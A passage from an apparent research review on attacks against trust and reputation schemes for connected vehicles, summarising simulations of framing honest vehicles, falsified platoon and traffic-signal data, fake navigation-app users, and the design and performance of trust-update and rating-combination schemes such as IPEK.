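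A more elaborate version targets collaborative perception, in which vehicles pool sensor data. A car behind a truck, for example, can learn about a pedestrian in front of the truck from another car with a clear view. But a participant may invent objects or erase real ones. Many defences look for this by comparing vehicles' reports. If one vehicle disagrees with the rest, the defence reduces its influence or leaves out its data.

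Trust systems that penalise disagreement rely on the assumption that a vehicle that disagrees is probably lying. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, show how to break that assumption with an attack called TrustFlip. The attacker puts a physical object on the road that looks different to lidar (laser ranging) from different sides. The targeted vehicle's detector misses it, while other vehicles' detectors find it. All the vehicles report honestly, but the target is in the minority, so the defence treats it as the liar. The attacker does not have to send a message or compromise a vehicle, so neither signatures nor limits on fake (Sybil) identities would stop the attack.

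Voting does not help much against TrustFlip. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, LEAVE coped with occasional false accusations as long as the errors were not correlated. TrustFlip makes the errors correlated, because every vehicle that can see the object has the same good-faith reason to doubt the target.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets. OPV2V, which is simulated, provided 430 short scenes, each with two to five connected vehicles. V2X-Real contains real sensor recordings, to which they added simulated lidar returns from the object. They used four perception systems. Vehicles share finished detections in PIXOR and PointPillars, and intermediate features computed by a neural network in Attentive Fusion and Where2comm.

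They also tested four defences. CAD compares maps of occupied and free space. MATE keeps a trust score for each vehicle. The score rises when the vehicle's tracked objects match the group's and falls when the vehicle misses an object it should have seen. LUCIA gives less weight to vehicles whose features differ from the others', and MADE drops vehicles whose data look anomalous. The table shows the OPV2V case with the highest attack success for each defence. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there.

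| Defence | Honest target flagged or suppressed, no attack | Same, under attack | Change in average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | −4.2 points |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | −5.8 points |
| CAD | not reported | 50.8% | not reported |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | +0.1 points |

The MATE figure, 87.76% before rounding, is the highest that the attack reached on either full dataset. It is the share of ten-frame sequences that ended with the target's trust below the threshold, while the other rows are based on single frames. CAD's figure is the share of frames in which it reported a conflict at the object's location, which is not quite the same as blaming the target. MATE did badly because it accumulates evidence over time. The vehicles disagree about the same object in frame after frame, so a single cause counts against the target repeatedly. On V2X-Real, the target's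 trust fell below MATE's threshold in 55.2% of sequences under attack, but also in 27.8% of sequences without an attack, because noisy recordings make even honest vehicles disagree.

The largest loss of average precision, 6.0 points, occurred with LUCIA and Attentive Fusion, even though the attack hardly changed how often the target's weight fell below the cut-off (32.9% of frames, compared with 31.7% without an attack). Accuracy can therefore fall with little change in trust. A vehicle can also lose all its influence with little effect on accuracy if others can see everything it sees. To estimate the largest drop in precision that losing the target could cause, Liu and colleagues left it out of every frame in scenes without an attack. Average precision fell by between 4.8 and 10.6 points, depending on the perception system. When they selected scenes that favoured the attacker, the attack's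 success rate reached 91% and the loss of precision reached 13 points.

These results assume an attacker that knew the perception model, the defence and its thresholds while preparing the object. On the road, it needed only to observe the surroundings and the vehicles' approximate positions. Tests with physical prototypes and stationary vehicles on a closed road confirmed that lidar readings differed by viewing direction as intended, but Liu and colleagues did not try the full attack in traffic. They measured the vehicles' perception but not their driving, so the results give no estimate of how many crashes the attack would cause. None of the defences permanently removed a vehicle, but a scheme that carried lost trust into later encounters could do the target more lasting harm.

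### Sensitivity and false blame

Liu and colleagues note that a defence must react to small disagreements to catch a deceptive vehicle that invents or erases a single object, but the same sensitivity allows a single misleading object to discredit an honest vehicle. In their tests, the defences that best resisted TrustFlip were generally those that reacted least to single objects.

Liu and colleagues separately tested a fifth defence, ROBOSAC, which compares whole lists of detected objects and accepts a group of vehicles if their lists overlap enough. In a scene with 20 objects, two lists that differ by one missing object overlap by 19/20, or 95%. The thresholds tested ranged from 30 to 80%, so such a discrepancy would pass easily, and TrustFlip rarely succeeded. However, a lying vehicle that erased one pedestrian from its list would also pass, because the overlap would be the same.

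Averaging LUCIA's features over larger areas can make it more resistant by diluting the disagreement about the object, but it also dilutes the evidence of real fabrication. Even when Liu and colleagues removed every trace of the object from the target's data, LUCIA flagged the target only moderately more often than with no attack. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that a defence missed the disagreement, not that it identified which vehicle is right. Evaluations of a defence should include small fabrications as well as false blame.

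The rules for updating a trust score involve a similar trade-off. An exponential average with a large weight a on new evidence quickly lowers the score of a vehicle that has just turned bad, but it does the same to an honest vehicle that an attacker has framed. The evidence ratio, if it does not discount old evidence, protects the framed vehicle but gives the real attacker more time. No threshold can separate the two cases if the recorded evidence is identical.

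### Leaving disputed regions out

Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, TrustReflect, which adds evidence from the vehicle under suspicion. Each vehicle runs the defence on its own perception and, if it would look malicious in some region, marks that region as uncertain in its messages. Other vehicles then leave the region out of their trust calculations. In the tests, a vehicle marked a region after disagreeing with the majority for two frames in a row. The method needs one extra message field and no retraining.

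TrustReflect reduced attack success by 35–100% relative to the undefended rate. In the cases in the table, the rate fell from 50.8 to 0.5% for CAD, from 52.1 to 9.2% for MADE and from 57.5 to 10.3% for LUCIA. For MATE it fell from 87.8 to 28.6%, which is still three times the 9.5% measured with TrustReflect and no attack. Accuracy recovered less consistently. Average precision rose by 3.2 points in the CAD case, but across the attacks on MATE it changed by between −1.1 and +0.9 points.

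The remedy relies on vehicles to be honest about their own uncertainty. A deceptive vehicle could invent an object and mark the region as uncertain to avoid a penalty, but it would gain little because the others would leave out the invented data too. It could do more harm by withholding the truth. If it is the only vehicle that can see a pedestrian behind a truck, it can mark that area as uncertain, and the others will lose the warning while its score stays the same. Liu and colleagues exclude this kind of omission from the attacks they consider, and they leave open how to tell honest doubt from strategic doubt. A scheme could penalise vehicles that mark regions as uncertain too often, but an attacker could then use a misleading object to make an honest vehicle do so and be penalised.

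## What the attacks do to traffic

A false message does damage only when a vehicle or traffic signal acts on it. Studies of trust scores mostly measure the share of attackers caught or the accuracy of a vehicle's perception, not the effects on traffic. To measure crashes, near misses and delays, researchers need a simulation in which vehicles or signals respond to false messages.

Most simulations of that kind do not model trust. Their vehicles believe every message, so the results show what an attacker can do once others believe it, which is roughly the position of a deceptive vehicle with a high trust score. They do not show how often a trust scheme would let an attacker reach that position, or how much harm it could do without losing its score, and there is much less evidence on those two questions.

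### Following a false leader

A platoon is a line of vehicles that use each other's radio messages to drive close together. Each follower uses these messages directly to set its acceleration, which makes platoons an obvious target. Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated nine vehicles in a single lane. Each vehicle used the positions and speeds of up to three vehicles ahead to calculate a suitable acceleration for following each one, then chose the lowest.

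The attack falsified the fifth vehicle's information about the three vehicles ahead. When they appeared to be 80 metres further away than they were, the fifth vehicle accelerated and hit the fourth 53 seconds after the attack began. When they appeared to be moving at a tenth of their true speed, it slowed down, and the vehicle behind it reached the 600-metre mark less than four seconds late. Forcing the fifth vehicle to brake for ten seconds delayed the one behind by about 11 seconds.

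In this model, lies cause crashes only when they make a vehicle speed up and the attack also corrupts that vehicle's own sensors, which a deceptive neighbour cannot do just by sending messages. A working radar would have shown the fifth vehicle that the gap was closing. A false report of slow traffic may be harder to dismiss, because a controller that always follows the more cautious of its radar and its radio will ignore an invented gap but still slow down for an invented queue.

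An attack can also disturb vehicles further back. In a simulation from *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the attacker falsified only the data on the link between the third and fourth vehicles. With an ordinary controller, the unwanted acceleration in the seventh vehicle was 99% as strong as in the fourth. A controller that estimated the false signal and compensated for it cut that ratio to 24% and also reduced the disturbance in the fourth vehicle. Neither controller used a trust score.

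Khattak, Smith and Fontaine (2021) simulated attacks on platoons that also received lane advice from roadside equipment. Silwal and colleagues report that conflicts during lane changes were a bigger problem in this study than rear-end collisions.

### One fake car at a bottleneck

At a merge or an intersection, a false message can affect vehicles on several roads. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues simulated a merge, a roundabout and an intersection without traffic lights in *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). In each case, a roadside unit kept all approaching CAVs in a single first-come, first-served queue and told each one which others to keep clear of. The CAVs planned their driving using this information, and no trust mechanism checked it.

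At the intersection, the attacker registered one fake vehicle that obeyed every rule but moved abnormally slowly. Traffic built up on the road where the fake vehicle claimed to be, and also on other roads, because the queue put vehicles from all of them in one order. (The later trust-based design by Ahmad and colleagues can reschedule the queue to relieve such hold-ups.)

At the merge, the attacker tried to cause a crash by placing a fake vehicle between two real ones and making it accelerate as hard as possible. Since the fake vehicle had no body, it could pass through the real one ahead. The real vehicle behind was keeping its distance from the fake one, so it followed and hit the real vehicle ahead.

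The attacker caused the roundabout crash by adding a constant error to one vehicle's data on its way to another. A digital signature would expose that tampering, but not the same false data if the first vehicle had sent it deliberately. In a fourth test, delaying one vehicle's data by three seconds made the next vehicle brake sharply, and the braking spread to the vehicles behind it. Each test was a single run chosen to illustrate a danger, so the results show that the attacks can work against this controller, but not how often they would succeed or how much delay they would cause.

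### Many kinds of lie in the same traffic

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) compared a much wider range of attacks in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*. Their simulation includes 76 attack profiles in nine groups, such as false speeds, replayed messages and invented vehicles. It is closed-loop, meaning vehicles react to false messages and their reactions alter the later traffic.

Each run covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 (20%) were attackers. Another 150 vehicles could change speed in response to messages. They had three applications, one for following the vehicle ahead, one for emergency-braking warnings and one for avoiding collisions at intersections. No vehicle had a trust score or a detector for false messages.

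The last column of the table counts collisions in which at least one vehicle was acting on a falsified message. Gaber and colleagues stress that the message did not necessarily cause the collision.

| What the attackers falsified | Collisions | Change | Linked to a false message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66 | – | 0 |
| Speed and forward motion | 105 | +39 | 17 |
| Identity, including invented vehicles | 76 | +10 | 7 |
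| Heading and turning rate | 75 | +9 | 0 |
| Position, or sudden disappearance | 74 | +8 | 1 |
| Vehicle length and width | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Message rate (flooding) | 65 | −1 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | −4 | 3 |
| Replayed or outdated data | 61 | −5 | 0 |
| Emergency and intersection warnings | 60 | −6 | 1 |
| All nine groups together | 66 | 0 | 7 |

False speeds stand out for the harm they cause. In one crash, a stationary attacker reported a speed of 46 m/s (about 166 km/h). The vehicle behind responded by accelerating from near standstill and hit the attacker two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. The number of false messages is a poor guide to harm, because flooding produced twice as many messages from attackers as most other attacks but hardly changed the collision total.

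The smaller changes in the table may be due to chance. Gaber and colleagues ran each case once, using one traffic scenario and the same random seeds throughout. If collisions happened independently, a count around 66 would typically vary by about 8 between runs, and the difference between two such counts by 11 or 12. By this rough estimate, the rise of 39 is unlikely to be due to chance, but every other change in the table could be. The lower totals therefore don't show that some lies make traffic safer.

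Some effects can also be absent from collision totals. When attackers lied about their length and width, collisions stayed at 66, but close encounters, in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding based on their actual motion, rose from 794 to 861. The combined attack produced 859. The increase of 67 suggests an effect, but two independent counts of this size would typically differ by about 40 by chance, so the test needs repeating with other seeds.

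Two simulation settings limit how well the collision figures apply to real vehicles. First, Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's safe-speed check whenever a reacting vehicle was following a command from one of its applications. A car could therefore drive into a stationary vehicle in front of it, which automatic emergency braking is supposed to prevent. Even without an attack, there were 66 collisions in a single hour, so this traffic is far from normal. Second, they disabled message security. This makes little difference to an insider who lies about its own speed, but certificates would limit how many false identities it could use.

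The most interesting result for trust schemes is a chain reaction. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and an honest vehicle behind it, A, began to move and truthfully broadcast its new speed. Another honest vehicle, B, received A's message less than a second after the lie and also accelerated from rest. B acted only on A's truthful messages during this sequence.

Checking A's honesty would not have helped B, because A was honest, and comparing A's message with the road would only have confirmed the message. A trust scheme would have to keep A from accepting the lie, or B would need its own reason not to follow A. If the chain ended in a crash, a scheme that rates vehicles by their driving might count it against A. Experiments that edit recorded messages cannot produce such a chain, because the recorded vehicles never react.

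### When near misses point the wrong way

Researchers often count near misses because crashes are rare. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this measure. Its simulated attacker floods a junction with junk data, which blocks messages instead of falsifying them. The CAVs no longer receive the broadcasts of when the light will change, which they depend on to decide whether to stop.

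Without them, CAVs either came to a controlled stop or kept driving on their own sensors, which in this model could not detect that the light was red. Bello and colleagues completed 954 runs with different shares of CAVs and different kinds of human drivers, and compared each attack run with a matching run without an attack. When CAVs followed the rule to keep driving, the attack increased their red-light running by 68%. But the share of dangerously close following fell by about three percentage points, and conflicts between crossing vehicles did not rise.

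Vehicles that ignore red lights don't queue at them, so queues were shorter and there were fewer chances of a rear-end conflict. Anyone who looked only at the conflict counts might have concluded that the attack made the junction safer. Under the stopping rule, red-light running rose by 12%, too small a rise to distinguish from chance.

A trust scheme that wrongly excludes an honest sender could cause the same problem, since the receiver loses the same information as if an attacker had blocked it. The vehicle's response to missing information may matter more than the cause of the loss.

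### Traffic signals

Some of the largest delays come from sending false data to a traffic signal. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin et al., 2018) studied I-SIG, a USDOT-sponsored system that times green lights using vehicles' broadcasts. I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real intersections. The attacker was a single parked vehicle that had a valid certificate and broadcast false data about its own speed and position.

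I-SIG can plan several stages of green lights ahead, but by default it planned only two because the roadside computer was too slow for more. With so short a plan, it minimised the number of unserved vehicles first and delay second. An attacker could therefore claim that it would arrive late, and the system would hold a light green for it while everyone else waited.

Planning five stages ahead largely solved this problem when every vehicle was connected. When some were not, the system had to estimate where they were, and the attacker could send a single false report that made it appear that a whole queue of unconnected vehicles was waiting. The table shows how much the attack increased total delay in simulations of a real intersection, using traffic that Chen and colleagues had filmed there.

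| Share of vehicles connected | Two-stage plan (default) | Five-stage plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +66.7% | +4.8% |
| 75% | +61.7% | +181.6% |
| 50% | +64.2% | +193.3% |
| 25% | +46.2% | +133.2% |

In the worst cases, cars waiting to turn left filled their short lane and blocked the lanes beside it, so the queues kept growing. In one run, the jam on one approach lasted for most of the hour. About 22% of the vehicles that arrived there during that period took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. These figures come from the worst part of one run and don't represent the attack's typical effect.

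Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how I-SIG worked. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker listened to the broadcasts from vehicles and signals and trained a decision tree (a model made of if-then rules) to predict the signal timing. The attacker then looked for the false data that would change the predicted timing most, and the attacks still caused excessive delay at the intersection. Separate hardware prevented the signals from giving conflicting directions a green light at once, so the attack threatened delays more than crashes.

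In a newer study, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) show that the attacker needs to know even less. They attacked a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning at a simulated intersection in Cologne. The attacker saw only its own approach and the current signal phase. In the main setting, it could add up to 20 invented vehicles to the reported queue in each of two lanes. Average waiting time rose from about 5 seconds to 15 or 16.

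The attacker chose its false reports with a model trained to imitate the controller, but simply reporting the longest allowed queue caused just as much delay, about 17 seconds. Adding random numbers of vehicles caused less, about 10 seconds. Even an attacker with full access to the controller could cause no more than 17 seconds of delay if it could only exaggerate its own queue.

Almost all the extra delay fell on drivers on the other approaches. An attacker with a different objective could shorten its own wait at their expense, which makes the attack attractive to selfish drivers as well as saboteurs. However, the attacker might need to control a device that reports the whole queue, or hold several identities, depending on how the signal collects its data. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated car could appear as 20.

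None of these three studies included a trust score. A score might help, since an attacker that repeatedly invents vehicles leaves a record, but the signal would need another source, such as a camera or road sensor, to check the reports against.

### Fake users in navigation apps

Navigation apps estimate traffic speeds from users' phones, so an attacker can fake a traffic jam by simulating slow-moving phones. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) demonstrated this in experiments with Waze, using software scripts that passed as real phones.

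*On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) simulates how fake app users affect traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, since testing this on real drivers would be unethical. Half the vehicles used an app that updated their routes as traffic changed. The fake users all reported moving at 0.5 m/s along selected roads, and the app could not filter them out. Over 54 attacks at different places and times, fake users made up about 3% of all users, and travel times rose by 20% on average.

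The 20% increase in travel time covers only drivers who avoided the target roads because of the attack, and only the part of the trip where their route changed. If that part normally took five minutes of a 20-minute trip, the whole trip would take one minute longer, or 5%. The attack had no clear effect on drivers who used the target roads anyway. During the morning rush hour, some attacks reduced the time that rerouted drivers lost in traffic.

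The 3% is also misleading because the fake users were concentrated on the target roads, where they made up 76% of users on average. As with false ratings, the attacker needed only a local majority, so taking the median speed instead of the average would not have helped. On an otherwise empty road, a single fake user could be enough, and only its reported speed mattered.

### When trust responds to the attack

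Very few traffic simulations let trust change as people or vehicles discover that they have been misled. Francos and colleagues do this in a simulated ride-hailing fleet and measure passengers left waiting. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) also lets trust change, and reports total travel time on a road network. The deceiver in that model is the source of route guidance, so no vehicle lies to another.

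The simulation covers 200 days of traffic on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls. Every day, drivers choose a route by combining their own experience with the guidance. From day 51 to day 100, the guidance understates travel times on routes that use any of ten central road links. For example, a 30% understatement makes a 20-minute route appear to take 14 minutes, which attracts too many drivers.

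The model calculates trust as an evidence ratio like the one in the beta reputation system. At the end of each day, each group of drivers compares the guidance with the actual travel times. The day counts as good evidence if the average error is below six minutes and as bad evidence if it is above. A bad day has five times the weight of a good one, and old evidence loses 5% of its weight per day. The model multiplies this trust score by the group's maximum reliance on guidance, which is 0.9 for connected CAVs, 0.7 for app users and 0.3 for drivers who prefer their own experience.

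The table shows how much the attack increased total travel time, averaged over the attack's 50 days. Under fixed trust, drivers never learn to doubt the guidance.

| Travel time understated by | Fixed trust | Adaptive trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +6.2% | +6.0% |
| 50% | +15.9% | +4.9% |
| 70% | +31.6% | +2.8% |
| 100% | +65.3% | +5.6% |

Adaptive trust gives almost no protection from the mildest attack, because the errors stay within the drivers' tolerance of six minutes (360 seconds). On the first day of an attack, the average error is about 536 seconds multiplied by the understatement. A 30% understatement produces an error of 161 seconds, well below the tolerance, so each day of false guidance counts as evidence that the guidance is reliable. At 70%, the error is 375 seconds, just above the tolerance, and trust starts to fall.

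This calculation puts the threshold at 67%, but in the simulation adaptive trust began to help at around 50%. This is probably because the attack draws more drivers onto the affected routes, which slows those routes and increases the errors.

With adaptive trust, the 30% attack did more damage than the 70% attack. An attacker would therefore add the most delay over several weeks by lying as much as it can without losing drivers' trust. Less tolerant drivers would accept less lying before they stopped believing the attacker, but they would also lose trust in honest guidance that is sometimes inaccurate.

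Averages over 50 days also hide the initial damage. In the most extreme attack, where guidance listed the affected routes as taking zero time, travel time peaked at 54% above normal before trust collapsed. That may be tolerable when the only harm is a few days of delay, but not when a single lie can cause a crash.

After the same extreme attack ended, total travel time returned to normal immediately, but trust took about 77 more days to recover to 95% of its earlier level. Ka and Ukkusuri call this period a hidden vulnerability window. Traffic looks normal, but drivers would pay less attention to honest guidance, such as a warning about a closed bridge. Trust recovers slowly because bad evidence takes about two weeks to lose half its weight, and each good day adds only a fifth as much evidence as a bad day did.

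Weighting bad days more heavily reduces the travel time an attack adds but slows the recovery of trust. In the 70% attack, raising their weight from equal to 15 times that of good days reduced the added travel time from 7.8% to 1.2% and lengthened the recovery from 38 days to 88.

When trust was fixed, CAVs made the network more vulnerable because they followed guidance most closely. In the 70% attack, the added travel time rose from 29.0% to 66.5% as their share rose from zero to 100%. With adaptive trust, it rose only from 2.5% to 5.3%.

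A larger test network, based on Anaheim in California, showed a similar pattern. The 70% attack added 14.5% with fixed trust and 2.2% with adaptive trust. The 30% attack added 2.9% and 1.6%, a difference about the size of the network's normal fluctuations. Ka and Ukkusuri chose the trust settings for illustration and did not estimate them from real drivers. The attacker lies by the same proportion every day and never adjusts to the drivers' trust.

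The threshold effect should also apply to vehicles that rate each other, because any rule that allows for honest sensor errors also allows lies of the same size, as with the small location lies in the ride-hailing simulations.

The percentages from this model do not apply to CAVs merging on a ramp. Drivers in the model deal with the same source every day and can fall back on their own experience when they stop trusting it. A CAV on a ramp may meet a vehicle once, for a few seconds, which is too short to build up evidence about it. Refusing to cooperate with a merging vehicle can also cause braking and delay, whereas ignoring a false route does a driver little harm.

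## Trust estimates that resist manipulation

Designers can make a trust score harder to exploit by changing the rule that updates it, discounting ratings from suspicious sources, or making vehicles wait for more evidence before they act. These changes also affect honest vehicles, which sometimes make mistakes and contradict each other. Catching more attackers therefore usually means excluding more honest vehicles or taking longer to decide.

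### Keeping track of uncertainty

A score of 0.5 can mean that nobody has observed a vehicle, or that it has behaved well and badly equally often. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the two cases in one of the earlier attempts to use evidence-based trust in traffic control. With r pieces of good evidence and s of bad, they calculate

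belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The trust score is belief plus half the uncertainty, which gives the same ratio as the beta reputation system. A vehicle with no history and one with 49 good acts and 49 bad ones both score 0.5, but the first has an uncertainty of 1 and the second 0.02.

Cheng and colleagues tested the framework at a simulated intersection where vehicles request permission to cross from a computer. The computer reserves a buffer of space and time around each vehicle, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the buffer's size. Between 20 and 100% of the vehicles were untrustworthy. Giving the policy access to trust scores reduced collisions by between just under 20% and 72%. When the designers stopped rewarding throughput and penalised collisions heavily, the policy set large buffers and no vehicles collided. The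 remaining collisions in the main test therefore probably resulted from rewarding throughput rather than from misjudged trust.

In simulated platoons of ten vehicles, each vehicle compared its neighbour's reported spacing and speed with its own sensor readings. Attackers without a record lost trust quickly, but those with a good record from earlier trips lost it more slowly because the old evidence still counted in full.

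### Heavier penalties for serious lies

IPEK, the scheme for hazard reports by Abasıkeleş-Turgut, makes trust easier to lose than to gain. A vehicle that witnesses a hazard compares the reports it has received with what it perceives, then updates its local trust T in each sender:

- If the report agrees, T becomes T + a(1 − T).
- If the report disagrees, T becomes (1 − b)T.

Both rates depend on the severity S of the event and the importance L of its location, each between 0 and 1. The reward rate is a = 0.15 × (0.6S + 0.4L). The penalty rate is b = 5a × (S + L − SL) × k, where k is 1 if both vehicles are at the hazard and falls as either gets further from it. The table shows the results with k = 1.

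| | Trivial event (S = L = 0.2) | Critical event (S = L = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward rate a | 0.030 | 0.135 |
| Penalty rate b | 0.054 | 0.668 |
| False reports needed to fall from 0.5 to below 0.1 | 29 | 2 |
| True reports needed to climb from 0.1 to 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Level that T drifts towards if 5% of reports disagree | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The bottom row shows that heavy penalties also hurt honest vehicles. If a vehicle's reports disagree with the witness's perception only 5% of the time, its trust score settles well below 1 even when both are honest. In simulations where a quarter of vehicles concealed severe hazards and gave false ratings, Abasıkeleş-Turgut raised the penalty factor from 5 to 7. IPEK became no better at ranking attackers below honest vehicles, but the share of honest vehicles it revoked rose from 7.8 to 26.1%, because scores fell while the revocation threshold stayed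 the same. Lowering the factor from 5 to 2.5 cut the share of attackers caught from 90 to 48%.

Weighting by severity stops an attacker from offsetting a lie about a crash with a few truthful reports about potholes. Replacing severity weighting with constant rates lowered the F1 score against these attackers from 0.845 to 0.745. F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Constant rates did slightly better against on-off attackers, whose lies don't depend on severity. A randomly chosen attacker scored lower than a randomly chosen honest vehicle 91% of the time with constant rates, compared with 88% with severity weighting.

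The factor k protects vehicles that may have misperceived a distant hazard. But IPEK calculates the sender's distance from the position in the sender's own message, so a liar could claim to be at the 250-metre limit and reduce its penalty by a fifth. None of the attacks on IPEK did this. Abasıkeleş-Turgut found no consistent benefit from k, so a designer could leave it out.

### Forgetting old conduct

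Discarding old ratings limits how long an attacker can benefit from a good record. *TruPercept* (2019), a scheme for collaborative perception, discards ratings more than 50 frames old. In a simulated test, a vehicle behaved honestly for 50 frames and then began inserting a false detection. Its score fell from 0.81 to 0.15 by frame 100, while an honest vehicle stayed at 0.82. But the same rule also clears an attacker's bad record after 50 frames of good behavior.

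A scheme that ignores all past ratings has a worse problem, because one bad round can push an honest vehicle's score below the threshold and get it revoked. TCEMD, an earlier scheme for emergency messages, recalculates each score from only the latest round of ratings. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut simulated it without attackers, it revoked 5.5% of honest vehicles for this reason.

### Discounting unreliable raters

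Witnesses send their local trust scores to a central authority as ratings. To discount false ones, IPEK checks how each rater treats many vehicles.

Every 50 seconds, the authority finds the median rating of each vehicle that at least three others have rated. For each rater that has rated at least three such vehicles, it then calculates d, the average distance between the rater's scores and these medians. The rater's new credibility is half its old credibility plus half of 1 − d/0.5, with negative values of 1 − d/0.5 counted as zero. A colluder whose ratings differ from the medians by an average of 0.5 or more loses half its credibility at each update. An honest rater with an average deviation of 0.1 keeps a credibility of at least 0.8, even if that average includes a harsh rating for a liar.

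Without this step, F1 against attackers that concealed severe hazards and gave false ratings fell from 0.845 to 0.432, and IPEK revoked 43% of honest vehicles. When all ratings were honest, the step did no measurable harm. Colluders could keep more credibility by giving less extreme ratings, but those ratings also did less damage.

Once most of a vehicle's raters are colluders, they control the median, and the test penalises the honest minority instead. In CREST, the follow-up to IPEK, Abasıkeleş-Turgut weights the median by each rater's credibility. If honest raters have credibility h and colluders c, colluders must make up h/(h + c) of the raters to control it. With h = 0.75 and c = 0.42, the average values in one IPEK test, that share is 64% instead of 50%.

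With 40% attackers, the change raised F1 from 0.475 to 0.922 against on-off attackers that also gave false ratings. However, every rater starts with full credibility, so the weighted median has no advantage in the first round. If colluders are already the majority then, honest raters lose credibility instead of the colluders.

### Combining conflicting ratings

The authority must combine many ratings of a vehicle into one score. IPEK does this with belief masses, which divide a total of 1 among "trusted", "risky" and "uncertain". A rater's weight w is its own trust score multiplied by its credibility. A rating of q puts wq on trusted, w(1 − q) on risky and the remaining 1 − w on uncertain, so a rater with little weight contributes mostly uncertainty.

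Suppose that one rater with a weight of 0.8 rates a car at 1 and another with a weight of 0.5 rates it at 0. To combine them, the authority multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second:

- Trusted and uncertain give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which supports trust.
- Uncertain and risky give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which supports risk.
- Uncertain and uncertain give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which stays uncertain.
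- Trusted and risky give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is conflict.

Dempster's rule discards the conflicting mass and scales up the other masses to sum to 1. Yager's rule adds the conflicting mass to the uncertain mass. The score in the last column is the trusted mass plus half the uncertain mass.

| | Trusted | Risky | Uncertain | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First rater | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
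| Second rater | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Combined by Yager's rule | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

IPEK uses Yager's rule to combine the new ratings, starting with those from the most trusted raters, and then to merge the result with the vehicle's earlier masses. Using this rule instead of Dempster's matters most when earlier ratings have convinced the authority that a vehicle is risky. If the risky mass has reached 1, no amount of favorable evidence can change it under Dempster's rule. If new evidence then assigns a mass of 0.6 to trusted, Yager's rule moves the conflicting 0.6 to uncertain. This raises the score from 0 to 0.3, so an honest vehicle that colluders have framed can recover.

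Dempster's rule did better than Yager's when honest evidence prevailed. With a quarter of vehicles concealing severe hazards and giving false ratings, Dempster's rule had an F1 of 0.911 and revoked 1.0% of honest vehicles, compared with 0.845 and 7.8% for Yager's rule. But it failed more abruptly, giving attackers better scores than honest vehicles in 12 of 120 runs with false ratings and nominally up to 30% attackers, compared with one run for Yager's rule. Dempster's rule suits an operator who is confident that attackers are rare.

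After combining the masses, IPEK shifts some mass towards "risky" if the latest evidence is mostly bad, but this shift had only a small effect. IPEK revokes a vehicle whose score stays below 0.39 for three updates in a row.

### How IPEK performed

Abasıkeleş-Turgut simulated eight attacks. The attackers lied about severe events, about events at important locations, on an on-off schedule, or at every opportunity. For each of these four patterns, they falsified either their reports alone or both their reports and their ratings. Attackers made up nominally 10 to 40% of 150 vehicles. The baselines were TCEMD and the beta reputation system without forgetting. Each scheme had one revocation threshold, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut chose for a single attack and kept for all the others. The table gives the range of average results with up to 25% attackers.

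| | IPEK | Beta reputation | TCEMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest vehicles revoked (false positives) | 0.9–15.5% | 7.8–49.7% | 26.0–41.4% |
| F1 | 0.76–0.98 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.37–0.72 |
| Time from first chance to attack until revocation | 178–445 s | 126–207 s | 138–342 s |

IPEK had a higher F1 score than both baselines in all 16 combinations of attack and attacker share. At its worst false-positive rate, however, it excluded about 17 of roughly 113 honest vehicles from the system within 1,000 seconds.

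Some of IPEK's lead comes from the fixed thresholds. When a quarter of vehicles lied constantly and gave false ratings, the beta system ranked attackers below honest vehicles almost as reliably as IPEK did, but its threshold was too high for those conditions, so it revoked half of the honest vehicles. Adjusting the threshold to the current spread of scores can perform worse than keeping it fixed. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut tried this while developing CREST, attackers distorted the spread so much that the threshold fell below their own scores. In the worst case, F1 was 0.077, compared with 0.716 for a fixed threshold.

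When colluders also falsified ratings, IPEK and the two baselines all broke down at about one third attackers, but IPEK's errors were skewed most heavily against honest vehicles. At a nominal 40% attackers, it revoked 68 to 100% of honest vehicles but only 5 to 45% of attackers. IPEK was also weaker than the beta system against on-off attackers with false ratings when attackers made up 30% or more of vehicles. When attackers falsified only their reports, IPEK still worked at 40% attackers, revoking fewer than 1.4% of honest vehicles.

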